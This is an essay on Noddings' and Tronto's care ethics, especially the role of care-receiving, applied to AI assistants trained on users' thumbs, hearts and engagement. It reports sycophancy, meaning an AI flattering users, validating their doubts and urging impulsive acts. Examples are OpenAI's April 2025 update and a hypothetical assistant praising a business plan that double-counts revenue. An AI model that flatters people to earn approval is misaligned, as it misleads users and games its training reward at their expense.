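# When Care Is Received: Noddings and Tronto on the Completion of Care, and What It Asks of AI Assistants

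## Care ethics and how AI assistants learn from users

Care ethics is an approach to moral philosophy that starts from relations in which people look after one another, such as those between parent and child, nurse and patient, or teacher and pupil. Most moral theories concentrate on the person who acts, but Nel Noddings, an American philosopher of education, held that caring is complete only when the person cared for receives it. The political theorist Joan Tronto likewise made "care-receiving" a phase of every act of care. Companies that build AI assistants also track how users respond. They record whether users thank the assistant, rate its answers and come back, and they use some of these records to train it. It is an open question whether such records can show that the assistant helped anybody. Care ethicists have considered a similar question about mothers and teachers since the 1980s.

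### What care ethics is

Accounts of care ethics usually begin with a dispute in psychology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* entry, Lawrence Kohlberg had described moral development as progress toward universal principles, and girls scored lower than boys on his scale. His student Carol Gilligan thought the scale was at fault. One of Kohlberg's test questions asked whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that his sick wife needs and he cannot afford. A boy called Jake treated this as a calculation and concluded that Heinz should steal the drug because life outranks property. A girl called Amy worried that Heinz would go to prison and leave his wife in a new predicament, and thought the druggist would change his mind if somebody explained the situation to him. Kohlberg's scale favoured answers like Jake's. Gilligan argued that Amy was reasoning just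 as maturely, about relationships that people could still mend.

Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* came out in 1982, and Noddings' *Caring* followed in 1984. Noddings began her career in the 1950s as a schoolteacher with a background in mathematics and physical science, according to the obituary *Remembering Nel Noddings (1929-2022)*, and many of her examples come from classrooms. The book's subtitle first called her approach "feminine". In the 2013 edition she changed the word to "relational", which describes the theory better.

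Held (2004), in *Care and Justice in the Global Context*, contrasts care ethics with the theories that dominated moral philosophy. Kantians test an act against universal principles that free and equal persons could all accept, while utilitarians choose the act that produces the most total welfare, counting everyone's equally. Both reason from an impartial standpoint and treat people as separate individuals. Care ethicists think this misses much of moral life, which goes on between particular people who depend on each other, often without having chosen to. In Held's example, a mother looking after her child may be pursuing an interest the two of them share, so calling her care selfish or self-sacrificing would distort it. Held also argues that empathy and responsiveness help a person see what a situation calls for, a role that Kantians and utilitarians deny to feeling.

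The utilitarian Peter Singer holds that people in rich societies do something seriously wrong if they give less than 1 percent of their income to relieve the worst poverty. Noddings, in *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, will not condemn a family just for giving less. The family may have spent the money on an operation for a dog it had taken personal responsibility for, and she would want to know what else the family was going through. For similar reasons, she rejects Kant's absolute rule against lying. She thinks most lies are wrong, but that a lie is sometimes more caring than the truth, depending on how it affects the person and others around them. Someone defending a flattering AI assistant could appeal to this concession.

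Care ethics has had many critics. Some object that Gilligan drew on narrow samples, such as students at elite colleges. Others suspect that the theory presents the self-sacrifice that women had to learn as a virtue, or that it has so few rules that people are left unsure what to do. Others worry that it favours family and friends. Held responds to worries about fairness by arguing that justice belongs inside care, so parents ought to treat their children evenly, and those who look after a frail old person should respect her autonomy when they can.

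### The carer and the cared-for

Noddings analyses caring as a relation between two parties. The carer, whom she first called the "one-caring", attends and responds to the other party, the cared-for. These are roles in an encounter, and Noddings (2012), in *The caring relation in teaching*, expects friends and other equals to swap them regularly. A parent and an infant cannot swap roles, and physicians and their patients mostly don't, but she insists that both sides contribute something even in these unequal relations.

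Noddings finds two marks in the carer. One is engrossment, or receptive attention, which she distinguishes from the usual advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. "I do not project; I receive the other into myself," she writes in a passage of *Caring* reprinted in Aiken's open textbook chapter, *Feminist Ethics*. Her example is a lunch with colleagues, one of whom she has never much respected. He starts to talk openly about how certain treatment in the wartime navy made him feel. She knows she would have behaved differently in his place, but that doesn't matter to her, and for the moment she feels what he says he felt. Her professional opinion of him hasn't changed, but she is now prepared to care for him.

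The other mark is motivational displacement. The carer's energy flows toward the other person's needs, and she sets her own projects aside for a while. A mother whose baby cries at night gets up before she has worked out what is wrong. The carer need not do whatever the other person wants, because Noddings says her energy flows toward the other and "perhaps, although not necessarily, toward his ends". In *Caring in education*, Noddings makes the same point about teachers. A caring teacher may disapprove of what a student wants and try to lead him to something better, but she has to take account of the feelings and desires he actually has and respond as positively as her own values allow.

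Both marks are states of mind, and it is far from obvious that software can have either. Developers can, however, shape the assistant's behaviour and observe the user's reaction to it.

### How approval trains an assistant

An AI assistant begins as a model that continues text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives such a model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and other half-relevant web text. A model that has had further training answers in two sentences and stops.

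Lambert describes the classic recipe for that further training, which OpenAI established in 2022, in three steps.

1. Developers train the model on well-made examples of questions and answers, until it reliably replies to what people ask.
2. They collect human judgements. Typically a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will approve of. It gives any answer a score.
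3. The assistant writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Then the cycle repeats.

In the standard method for the second step, the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the answers' scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. A lead of one point raises it to about 73 percent, and a lead of two points to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

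The winning answer in this procedure need not be right. Lambert notes that the person choosing only judges it better than the alternatives on the screen, and sometimes every answer shown is wrong. He calls the resulting score a proxy at best. For mathematics and some other tasks, developers can also reward a model when an automatic check confirms the result, and this kind of training has grown quickly. But no automatic check can confirm that a piece of advice did somebody good, so for advice developers still rely heavily on human judgement.

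The people whose judgments train AI assistants have traditionally been paid annotators working from written guidelines. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose learning directly from users instead, because annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. At Meta, they trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the company's chatbot would receive a heart from the user. Only about one message in a thousand gets one, so they built a training set of a million examples in which hearted replies were far more common than in actual use.

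Other developers combine users' reactions with other sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tries to reward correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and reports that an update in April 2025 added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta continued to base rewards mainly on trained annotators' judgements because the user data was noisy even after heavy filtering, and it used predictions of users' behaviour in a supporting role. It is hard to know from outside how much users' reactions shape any particular assistant today. Lambert points out that some companies train on these reactions, while others use them only to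 compare models.

### What companies can record

A feedback signal is anything a user does that a developer records as a sign of approval or disapproval. Some signals are deliberate, such as tapping a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Others are by-products of ordinary use, and the user may not know that the developer treats them as feedback.

| What the user does | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Picks one of two answers shown side by side | Lambert; OpenAI |
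| Taps thumbs up or thumbs down | OpenAI; Nie and colleagues |
| Adds a heart to a reply | Han and colleagues |
| Writes a comment on a reply | Nie and colleagues |
| Asks for the reply again | Nie and colleagues |
| Sends another message within ten minutes | Nie and colleagues |
| Sounds pleased or displeased in the next message | Han and colleagues |
| Comes back the next day | Han and colleagues |

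A typed thank-you belongs with the pleased or displeased messages because software can score its tone. A tap can also provide more than a rating. When a user of Anthropic's assistant Claude presses either thumb, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT improves through training on people's conversations unless they opt out, and that those who have opted out can still send a thumbs up or down.

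Two further measures, engagement and retention, describe use over time. Engagement is how much people use a product. Nie and colleagues, whose stated goal was to raise engagement, measured its breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of periods in a test week in which a user was active, averaged over all users. Depth is the average amount of use among those who used the product at least once. Suppose one user sends messages on all seven days, 60 in total, a second sends 20 on three days, and a third sends none. If the periods are days and use is counted in messages, breadth is about 48 percent and depth is 40 messages, because depth excludes the third user. Retention is whether people come back. Han and colleagues counted users as retained if they were active at some point between the eighth and fourteenth day after first using the chatbot.

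The last term is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gathers several definitions and finds one especially popular, on which a sycophantic model gives answers that match the user's beliefs at the expense of true ones. That definition is a little narrow. When OpenAI called its April 2025 update sycophantic, it meant that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts, as well as flattering them and agreeing with false claims. Praise is not sycophantic in itself, since a good plan deserves some.

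### The business plan

Suppose a woman is about to put her savings into a business and asks an AI assistant to check her business plan. The plan counts some of the revenue twice, so the business looks healthier than it would be.

In one version of the story, the assistant praises the plan, and the user is delighted and thanks it. In the other, the assistant points out the double counting, and the user leaves annoyed but corrects the plan a week later.

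The developer sees the first conversation end in a message that any tone-scoring software would mark as positive, and perhaps in a heart. The second breaks off, possibly with a thumbs down. She makes her correction a week later in her own document, so the developer has no record of it unless she returns to mention it. A reward model trained on many pairs like this one would learn to score the praise higher.

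Someone who judges by rules may approve of the second assistant simply because it was honest. A utilitarian would want to know how much money the correction saved. Care ethicists ask about the woman herself, who welcomed the answer that left the mistake in her plan but resented the one she later acted on. In which version, if either, did she receive care? And could the assistant's developers ever find out from what she did in the chat?

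## Noddings: caring is completed when the cared-for receives it

On Noddings' account, whether the woman with the business plan received care depends partly on the woman. Noddings (1984), in *Caring*, gives a whole chapter to the cared-for, and at the centre of it is a formula. W stands for the carer and X for the cared-for:

(W, X) is a caring relation if and only if

1. W cares for X, and
2. X recognizes that W cares for X.

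The first condition requires the carer's two marks, engrossment and motivational displacement. (Noddings calls the carer "she" and the cared-for "he" to keep them apart.) For X to recognize W's care, he has to receive it honestly, without hiding from it or denying it. Noddings doesn't also require that W know that X has recognized her care, or that X know that W knows, since such conditions could go on forever. If the formula stays true when W and X change places, the caring is mutual.

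X can recognize care only if the other person does care. A lonely man who wrongly believes that a swindler is fond of him is not in a caring relation, however happy he is. X also has to recognize an attitude more than a service. Noddings observes that people may accept a large favour graciously but resent it because the giver grudged it, and may shrug at a small, generous act but be privately glad of it. She also cites psychologists who found few differences between the child-rearing practices of accepting and rejecting parents, but did find differences in how the children behaved. She concludes that children sense the attitude itself. This evidence is weak, since the researchers may have missed the practices that mattered.

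### Why the cared-for has a part in it

Noddings starts by claiming that caring, in her sense, is a relation. She borrows from mathematics, where a relation is a set of ordered pairs generated by a rule. Because the pairs are ordered, (mother, infant) can belong to the set even if (infant, mother) does not. Her rule describes what both members of a pair experience, so no description of the carer alone can show that a pair belongs.

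Suppose W has attended closely to X and done her best for him, but X doesn't believe that she cares. An onlooker who could see both of them would have to report, however reluctantly, that something was missing. Noddings thinks W has to concede this, though she will be tempted to insist that she does care and that something is wrong with X.

Many readers will object to this because it makes one person's caring depend on someone else. Noddings replies with Aristotle's idea that one process may be fulfilled in another, and uses teaching as her example. Some philosophers deny that teaching depends on learning, understandably, because a teacher can do everything well and the student may still learn nothing. But it also makes sense to say that she hasn't taught him fractions until he has learned some. Noddings thinks it makes just as much sense to say that caring is completed when the cared-for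 receives it.

The comparison with teaching shows that caring could depend on the cared-for, but not that it does. The argument therefore rests mainly on the claim that caring is a relation, and in ordinary speech the word can also describe a person. People who call a nurse caring usually mean something about the nurse. In *Two Concepts of Caring*, a reply to the philosopher Michael Slote, Noddings (1999) admits that she was unaware of the two meanings when she began working on the subject in 1979. Slote treats caring as a virtue, which a person can have alone. Noddings keeps that sense of the word but starts from the relation, partly because an anthropologist, Jim Gibbs, had persuaded her that the desire for caring relations is universal but that caring as a trait may not be.

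Noddings also thinks that a theory of carers' virtues overlooks what infants, students and frail old people give back. Slote had found it odd to give people moral credit for accepting care. Noddings replies that they deserve "a huge thank-you", though we usually expect them to thank their carers. Her argument may persuade someone who wants to know what happened between two people more than someone who mainly wants to judge carers' characters.

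### When care does not arrive

X may be paranoid, or so ill that nothing W does can reach him. Noddings calls the caring in such cases "only partly actualized". W can still say "I care", but Noddings takes this as shorthand for something like "I have done my part, or am ready to".

In her reply to Slote, Noddings allows that a carer like W may earn full moral credit for heroic efforts and still have to acknowledge that the relation is not one of caring. She suggests calling this a "no-fault failure" and gives the example of a school where students complain that nobody cares while their teachers care deeply. If the school gives them no chance to get to know each other, blaming either side would be beside the point. In *Caring in education*, Noddings asks whether such schools need smaller classes, more time for teachers and students together, or less pressure from standardized tests.

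Stengel (2009), in *Caring's "Third"*, goes further and holds that one person cannot fail at caring, because there is only the absence of a relation. That seems too generous. Noddings claims in *Caring* that not every failure deserves blame, so some may.

Noddings also uses completion to limit what people owe one another. She writes in *Caring* that she has no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because that caring could not be completed unless she abandoned people she is already bound to care for. In *Complexity in Caring and Empathy* (2010), she still held that completion is often missing when people try to care for distant strangers. Elsewhere, however, she proposes that governments take on the relief of world poverty, so that the duty doesn't rest on each family separately.

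### What counts as reception

Noddings, in *The caring relation in teaching*, says the cared-for has the simple and crucial role of showing somehow that the care has reached him. A student might smile and nod, ask further questions, or return to an agreed project with renewed energy. Noddings (2008), in *Caring and Peace Education*, adds an infant's smile and a patient's sigh of relief, and *Caring* describes "happy growth before her eyes". Without some such response, Noddings will not call the relation caring, no matter how hard the carer has tried.

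The cared-for need not be grateful, or even address the carer. A student may eagerly pursue a line of study that his teacher encouraged and never mention it to her, but she sees him at work and knows that her care was received. Noddings says that a carer's energy flows toward the cared-for's projects, so the student's project is a natural place to look for signs that the care reached him. *A critique of Noddings' care ethics from a trauma-informed perspective* (2026) charges that Noddings risks a "transactional economy of gratitude", but anyone making this charge has to address these passages.

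In one of her stories, a mother has two sons, about twelve or thirteen, who each sometimes come home late for dinner. One sees the worry on her face, apologizes, and bursts out with what a good time he had. The other apologizes too, and explains that he lost track of time and that there was a lot of traffic. His apology is polite and explains his lateness better than his brother's, but he hasn't responded to his mother's worry or relief, or told her anything about his evening. She is a little ashamed to notice that she feels more drawn to the first boy.

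Noddings thinks the first boy contributes to the relation by responding to the particular feeling his mother had at the door and by letting her know what delights him, which makes it easier for her to support him next time. Such responses also help carers keep caring. When a class doesn't respond, a teacher's caring tends to turn into what Noddings calls "cares and burdens", and eventually she needs care herself.

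For Noddings, the cared-for must respond to care, but he need not be able to state that someone is caring for him. She draws on Martin Buber, the philosopher of dialogue, who distinguished meeting someone as a "Thou", a whole person, from dealing with him as an "It", a thing with properties. Buber insisted that relation is reciprocal, but he also wrote that it can hold even if the person addressed as Thou does not hear this "in his experience". Noddings reconciles these seemingly contradictory statements by pointing out that Buber reserves "experience" for the world of objects, so that to experience something is already to have made it into a thing one can describe. The cared-for can therefore respond to care without experiencing it in Buber's sense.

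This reading includes infants, as it must, because mother and baby are her model for all other caring. But it fits poorly with the formula "X recognizes that W cares for X", which seems to describe a thought that a six-week-old baby presumably doesn't have when it wriggles. Either "recognizes" means much less than usual here, or the formula is stricter than the examples. The examples seem the better guide to what she meant, but they leave the idea vague, as Bennett (2023) complains in *Degrees of Care*.

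Suppose a friend, rather than an AI assistant, had told the woman about the double counting, and she had likewise been annoyed at first and corrected it a week later. Noddings' list includes renewed work on one's own project, so the woman may have received the friend's care despite her annoyance. But the correction doesn't prove that she did. She may have come to see that he was looking out for her, or she may have used his information and still thought him a pedant.

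If a friend praised her plan in order to be liked, her thanks would be harder to count as reception, because there was no care for her to recognize. Noddings says something similar about parents. They cannot always please their children immediately, and a parent who always tries to may want credit for caring more than she wants the child's good.

### Responses that only look like reception

Near the end of the chapter, Noddings asks what a person should do when someone who is supposed to care for him doesn't seem to care. Her answer includes several kinds of behaviour that an outsider could easily mistake for a genuine response to care.

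Obedience is the most familiar response that can be mistaken for receiving care. Tradition tells children, patients and students to respect those who do things for their own good, and a child who complies looks well cared for. Noddings thinks the child may instead have given up being a subject and become one of the carer's objects. *Caring in education* describes students who say, with some admiration, that a teacher is tough and makes them work. They do what she tells them and escape from their studies whenever they can. They agree, rather guiltily, that she is "caring", but they do not feel cared for. If Noddings is right about these students, people can sincerely say that someone cares without having received that care.

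A related example comes from John Holt's book *How Children Fail*. A teacher using coloured rods to teach fractions held up a black rod, seven units long, and a blue one, nine units long, and asked what the blue was of the black. Barbara, usually a thoughtful pupil, said "seven-ninths". When the teacher hesitated, Barbara went red, stared at him and not at the rods, and said "nine-sevenths". That was correct, but Holt saw no sign that she knew why. For Noddings, a student who studies the teacher's wishes instead of the problem, as Barbara did, collects ways of satisfying teachers, and the student's own learning suffers.

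The self-centred person expects other people to be engrossed in him, tells them everything about himself, and flourishes, but he never notices that anyone is caring for him. To the carer, he may look almost the same as somebody who has received her care, and Noddings says that such relations may be "actually half-caring". Noddings thinks the carer may eventually realize how little she matters to him and withdraw. This case is a problem for Noddings's own list, because free sharing and happy growth are both on it.

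In other cases the cared-for is very aware of the other person's feelings. A parent who "lives for" her child may demand that he behave like a happy, well-loved child when she really wants someone to look after her. When the child obliges, he becomes the carer and smiles for her sake. Noddings grants that this can be generous, but she thinks the deception warps the relation and can become very hard on both of them. It can become real caring if the parent sees what has happened and responds, though then the child is the carer and the parent is the cared-for.

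Noddings thinks this reversal is more common than ethical heroism, the alternative she admires. The ethical hero feels that care is missing, but interprets everything the other person does as charitably as he can and responds to what she should have meant. He may tell himself that the fault is his, or that she is trying too hard. He can usually do this because others have cared for him well, or because she did when he was small. Noddings doubts that anyone could do it if nobody had ever seemed caring to him. She calls it the way of "hope and beauty", and thinks it may help to bring about a caring relation. But until that happens, she holds, the hero is not actually cared for, even if he behaves as though he is.

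No single response on her list, then, proves that care has been received, and she offers no test for telling a genuine smile from one put on for a parent's benefit. She recommends that teachers get to know their students over time by watching them, listening to them and working beside them, preferably for three years rather than one. She adds that even this gives no guarantees.

### Welcoming a response without demanding it

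A carer may gladly accept the cared-for's response, but Noddings says that demanding it is "both futile and inconsistent with caring". It is futile because she values a free response, and a response to a demand is at best obedience. It is inconsistent because a carer's energy should go toward the other person, and a carer who insists on signs of appreciation turns it back toward herself. She should meet the cared-for as a subject, which Noddings contrasts with manipulating him as an object or treating him as "a data source".

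The last phrase needs qualifying, since Noddings wants carers to learn from responses. In a passage from *Starting at Home* (2002) that Bennett quotes, she says the carer "monitors her efforts" through them. A nurse who sees that her patient is still in pain and moves the pillow is monitoring. The difference between this and collecting data seems to be the purpose of the attention. The nurse looks at the patient's face because she wants him to be comfortable. If she looked mainly to find out how well she was doing, she would be collecting data, and a company that asks its users for a thumbs-up may be doing much the same.

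Noddings kept to this even when writing about teachers under severe strain. *Caring* describes urban schools where students attack teachers, verbally and physically, and treat them as the enemy whatever the teachers do. She says parents might reasonably talk to their children about how difficult teaching is, but nobody can command a student to respond. She recommends changing the schools instead, even if that makes them less efficient and limits the programmes they can offer. She also suspects that ordering teachers to make students behave in specified ways contributes to burnout, because it reduces the free response from students that makes the job worth doing.

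The cared-for has some responsibility. If he perceives that someone cares for him and denies it, Noddings says he is in "an internal state of untruth". This is a judgement about his honesty, and it does not give the carer a right to demand anything in return.

### Whose needs count

Well-meant care often fails to reach the cared-for because the carer is responding to a need she has assumed. In *Identifying and responding to needs in education*, Noddings (2005) distinguishes expressed needs, which come from the cared-for, from inferred needs, which come from the person trying to care. Noddings elsewhere calls inferred needs "assumed" needs. A teenager may want to learn a craft, which is an expressed need, while his father is sure that he needs academic mathematics, which is an assumed one.

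People can express a need without asking for anything. They express needs through behaviour as well as words, and sometimes they hide them. Noddings quotes an eleven-year-old who came to school with bruises. She sometimes misbehaved on purpose so that teachers who noticed the bruises would think she had deserved them, and would not pity her or fetch the principal. A teacher who worked out that she needed safety would not be imposing that need on her, because it was already her own, but nobody could have learned of it by asking what she wanted.

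Nor does everything that people want amount to a need. Noddings proposes treating a want as a need when

- it is intense or lasts for some time;
- it serves an end that is good or at least harmless, and that would be hard to reach without the thing wanted;
- the people asked are able to grant it; and
- the person who wants it is willing and able to contribute.

A child who wants a bicycle might save some of his allowance toward it. Even a need that passes may deserve some questioning. Students who work hard for high grades please their teachers, but Noddings thinks this is a trap because many of them have stopped caring about learning. A good teacher will help them get the grades and also try to revive the interest they had when they started school.

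The distinction between needs separates two kinds of teacher. "Relational carers", as Noddings calls them, listen to their students and work, at least to some degree, with the needs they express. "Virtue carers" usually decide what all their students must learn and how they must behave before meeting them, and then work conscientiously to bring it about. According to Noddings, their students remember them for saying, "Some day you'll thank me for this!" She credits their effort and good intentions, but they often fail to establish caring relations, and she thinks the students who most need such relations suffer most.

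Noddings gives two extreme examples of virtue carers. One is Thomas Gradgrind in Dickens's *Hard Times*, who loves his daughter and forbids her fairy tales, so she grows up out of touch with her own feelings. The other is the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's father, an inflexible man whose sons could not make him understand their hopes. Three of the sons killed themselves, though Noddings doesn't hold him solely responsible. Most virtue carers do far less harm, and she concedes that there are probably few pure examples of either type.

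Some students thank a tough teacher years later. The formula doesn't specify when the cared-for must recognize the care, so it seems to allow for a student who sees at thirty that his teacher cared about him at fifteen. But the teacher can't count thanks she only predicts as a response. There was no caring relation while he was fifteen and felt that nobody cared, and she couldn't tell how he was doing from her confidence about the future.

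The woman with the business plan asked someone to check it, so the honest critic who points out the double counting is responding to an expressed need. The flatterer is responding to an assumed one, guessing at what she would enjoy hearing.

### How a carer refuses

Raja Halwani, whose objection to Noddings Stengel discusses, imagined a carer whose cared-for has a harmful project. If caring means putting one's energy behind the other person's goals, the carer seems bound to help. Noddings had denied this from the start. Her carer looks for the need behind the request, and if she can't or won't meet that need, she owes the cared-for some other response that keeps communication open. Noddings adds that the carer may have to explain that meeting the need would hurt other people. Even when the need disgusts her, she avoids hurting the person who has it and looks for ways to make their relation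 healthier.

*Caring* illustrates this with a student who cheats. The teacher begins with the best motive she can honestly attribute to him: she knows that he wants to do well, or that he wanted to help his friend. She then explains fully why she can't allow cheating, without hiding her own reservations about the rules. She doesn't need to punish him, because she is concerned with how he will think about such choices afterwards.

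Sometimes the refusal is only partial. A student tells his mathematics teacher that he hates school, and mathematics most of all. Noddings wants her to put the syllabus aside and talk with him about other things until he trusts her. After that he may agree to work on the mathematics, or the two of them may decide that he can reasonably take another path. *Starting at Home*, as Stengel quotes it, describes the aim of such negotiations as a decision "acceptable (or nearly acceptable) to both parties". Some people will still go away angry, and Noddings allows for periods of silence, after which the two may resume the relation. She also expects the carer to keep thinking about the person she has disappointed, so a teacher who rightly fails a lazy student still has to consider how to help him.

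People can also get what they asked for without receiving any care. *Caring* describes a couple whose very bright daughter had spent two serious illnesses reading in bed and was now bored with her class. They asked the school to let her skip a grade. The staff met them cordially, said "We understand" and "Of course", and explained that professional parents always push their children. As the couple argued harder, the smiling answers came faster. In the end they asked for the opinion of the school psychologist, who recommended moving the girl up because she was large for her age and socially mature and had a tested IQ above 160. The parents got their way, but they never felt comfortable with school officials again.

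## Tronto: care-receiving as a check on care

The couple whose daughter skipped a grade got the decision they wanted but still felt that nobody at the school had cared about them. Noddings is interested in that feeling, while Joan Tronto would probably have started by finding out whether the girl was still bored.

In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), Tronto uses a very broad definition of care that she developed with Berenice Fisher. It covers everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world so as to live in it as well as they can. Washing somebody's laundry and tuning a piano are both care. Marketing a new product is not care in itself, though people can do business partly in order to care. Tronto and Fisher chose not to model care on a mother and her child because that picture romanticizes the pair and because few societies leave child-rearing to the birth mother alone.

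Held and others have objected that this definition includes almost any economic activity, even retail sales. Randall (2018), in *Values in Good Caring Relations*, adds the case of someone who devotedly counts and tends a thousand blades of grass. This person seems to be maintaining a world, but nobody could learn much about good care from the example. The objection has some force, although Tronto uses the word "care" more narrowly than her definition allows. She generally reserves it for work that also involves a caring disposition, which would exclude a nursing-home worker who checks vital signs and thinks of it purely as a job.

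### Phases and virtues

Tronto and Fisher divide care into four phases, and Tronto pairs each with a virtue. One of her examples is volunteers who brought meals to people with AIDS.

| Phase | What happens | Virtue | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Somebody notices a need and judges that someone should meet it | Attentiveness | People who can hardly walk may be unable to shop |
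| Taking care of | Somebody accepts responsibility and works out what to do | Responsibility | An agency finds food, money and volunteers |
| Care-giving | Somebody does the work | Competence | A volunteer arrives with a meal |
| Care-receiving | The person or thing cared for responds, and somebody judges the response | Responsiveness | The recipient eats, or objects |

Different people often carry out different phases of care, and they may disagree. A nurse giving a treatment may notice something that the physician who chose it missed or thought unimportant, but correcting physicians is not usually part of a nurse's job. In bureaucracies, the people who decide how to meet needs are often far from where care is given and received, and Tronto thinks the care may well suffer. An AI company's engineers are in much the same position.

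Tronto's discussion of competence shows how much results matter to her. In her example, a school short of money orders a man who knows no mathematics to teach it, and he does his best. Many philosophers would hesitate to blame him, and Noddings might call it a no-fault failure. Tronto is less willing to excuse him, because if his good intentions are enough, the administrators can say they have taken care of mathematics while the students learn none.

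Twenty years later, in *Caring Democracy*, Tronto (2013) added a fifth phase, "caring with". Citizens care with one another when the ways they meet needs are consistent with justice, equality and freedom for all. She lists plurality, communication, trust, respect and solidarity as its virtues. A city could feed every housebound person well and still not meet this standard if it left all the work to badly paid women.

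### What the response is for

Care-receiving is easy to overlook because it comes after the carer has done the work. Tronto includes it because she considers it "the only way to know that caring needs have actually been met". Until then, everyone is relying on how the need was described by whoever first noticed it, and that person may have been wrong.

The carer may also be right about the need and wrong about how to meet it. Tronto imagines a volunteer who brings a hot meal to a woman with limited mobility. Feeding her would be quicker, and another client is waiting, but the woman would rather feed herself. She gets her dinner either way, so a log of meals delivered would look the same whether or not she had kept her dignity, but her response could reveal the difference. In *Caring Democracy*, Tronto adds that meeting one need brings up others, so one round of care often leads to another.

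Tronto's first examples of a response to care are that the tuned piano sounds good again, the patient feels better, and the starving children look healthier. Noddings looks for signs that the cared-for has sensed the carer's attitude, which a piano cannot do. For the woman with the business plan, Tronto could count the state of the plan as part of the response. Some of the revenue was counted twice, and that error is fixed after the honest critic's feedback but remains after the flatterer's, however warmly she thanked him.

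But if any change in the person or thing counts as a response, the claim that responses are the only way to know whether care has worked is nearly true by definition. A technician who checks a piano with a pitch meter is also observing its response. The claim is still useful as advice to look at the receiver as well as the work.

Tronto also describes circumstances in which responses to care mislead, although she doesn't raise them as difficulties for the fourth phase. People often resent needing help and turn the resentment on whoever provides it, so they can respond angrily even when the care is good. They can also be content with poor care. Tronto takes from the economist Amartya Sen the idea of "small mercies", the satisfactions that keep people barely above survival and that may seem sufficient where most people can hope for nothing more. A carer therefore has to know something about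 what the person expected to interpret their response.

### Responsiveness and the carer's power

Tronto introduces responsiveness as the care-receiver's response to care, but most of what she says about it concerns carers, who should "remain alert to the possibilities for abuse that arise with vulnerability". By 2013 she had explicitly made responsiveness the virtue of whoever observes and judges the response.

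Someone who needs care is, to that extent, in the power of the person who provides it. This is easy to miss when the receiver has the higher status. An office worker doesn't feel vulnerable to the janitor who takes away the garbage, but would quickly notice if the janitor stopped coming. Children and frail old people are more obviously vulnerable, and not only to neglect. Their carers, including those who sincerely want to protect them, may come to assume they can define what the people in their care need. Tronto calls this paternalism, and she worries that a temporary need for help can turn into permanent dependency.

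Tronto's remedy is to consider the other person's position "as that other expresses it". Like Noddings, she distrusts imagining yourself in someone else's shoes, because you are likely to bring your own assumptions. But Noddings' carer takes in the other person's feelings, while Tronto's relies on what the other person expresses, which an outsider could check more easily.

Randall thinks responsiveness means both meeting the need and paying attention to how the other person received the care. Without that attention, he argues, good care can degenerate because the carer doesn't know whether it is still appropriate. He drops competence from the list of caring values, since torturers need it too, and treats it as a means to responsiveness.

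Jesenková (2025), in *The Relationship of Care and Power*, accepts that a balance of power makes abuse less likely, but she thinks any such balance is temporary unless both individuals and institutions cultivate responsiveness. If she is right, giving users more control over an AI assistant would be a worthwhile way to reduce the inequality, but the company would still need to find out how they were getting on.

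### When somebody else has to judge

A patient in a coma cannot report how the care went. In *Caring Democracy*, Tronto says that the receiver need not be the one who responds, because some receivers can't. Other people in the setting may then be able to judge whether the care was sufficient or successful. She still insists on some response. The piano example already implied that the response could come from someone else, since somebody else has to hear that the piano is in tune.

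Tronto doesn't specify who these other people are, or what should happen when they disagree with a receiver who can speak. A nurse who sees that the patient is sleeping better is a better witness than a manager who wants the bed. Given her worries about paternalism, Tronto presumably wouldn't let either of them overrule a patient just because they know more medicine.

Bennett considers it a weakness that Noddings doesn't seem to let third parties judge in this way, though he notes a passage in *Caring* where she acknowledges something similar. In Noddings' theory, an onlooker can report that X has not received W's care, but nobody else can receive it for him. On Tronto's account, a daughter who sees that her unconscious father's bedsores have healed can establish that the nurses met his need.

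### Does Tronto require recognition?

Bennett calls the stricter view, that one person has cared for another exactly when the other sees what was done as caring, the recognition claim. He finds it in Noddings and in Eva Kittay, a philosopher who writes about disability, but not in Tronto. Noddings treats reception as part of what makes a relation caring. For Tronto, as Bennett reads her, the response is evidence of how well the care went, and the standard is how well all the phases fit together. On this reading, care that the receiver doesn't see as care may still be care, though perhaps not the best.

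Kittay reads Tronto differently. According to Bennett, Kittay's 2019 book counts Tronto among those who give the care-receiver a pivotal role. In Potma's 2016 interview, *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*, Kittay says that Tronto mentions what Noddings calls completion as the final phase, and that it has remained underdeveloped. Kittay prefers "taking up" to "receiving", which makes the cared-for sound passive. She thinks an unconscious person's body can take up care even though he can't do so consciously.

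Some of Tronto's writing supports Kittay. Tronto says that care consists of its phases, so care without one of them would seem unfinished. *Caring Democracy* calls for some response in every case. Her remarks on competence go further, asking how people could demonstrate that they care if they had adequate resources but didn't do the work competently.

However, none of these passages requires the receiver to recognize anything as caring. Tronto's first example of care-receiving is a piano, which can't do that. She also says that people can identify care by what a practice aims at, so an attempt that fails could still count as care.

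In *Caring Democracy*, Tronto warns, for political reasons, against defining all care as good care. She cites Uma Narayan's account of British colonialism in India, which its supporters justified at home as care that would make Indians Christian and civilized. If care is good by definition, rulers who persuade the public to call their rule "care" have already done much to justify it.

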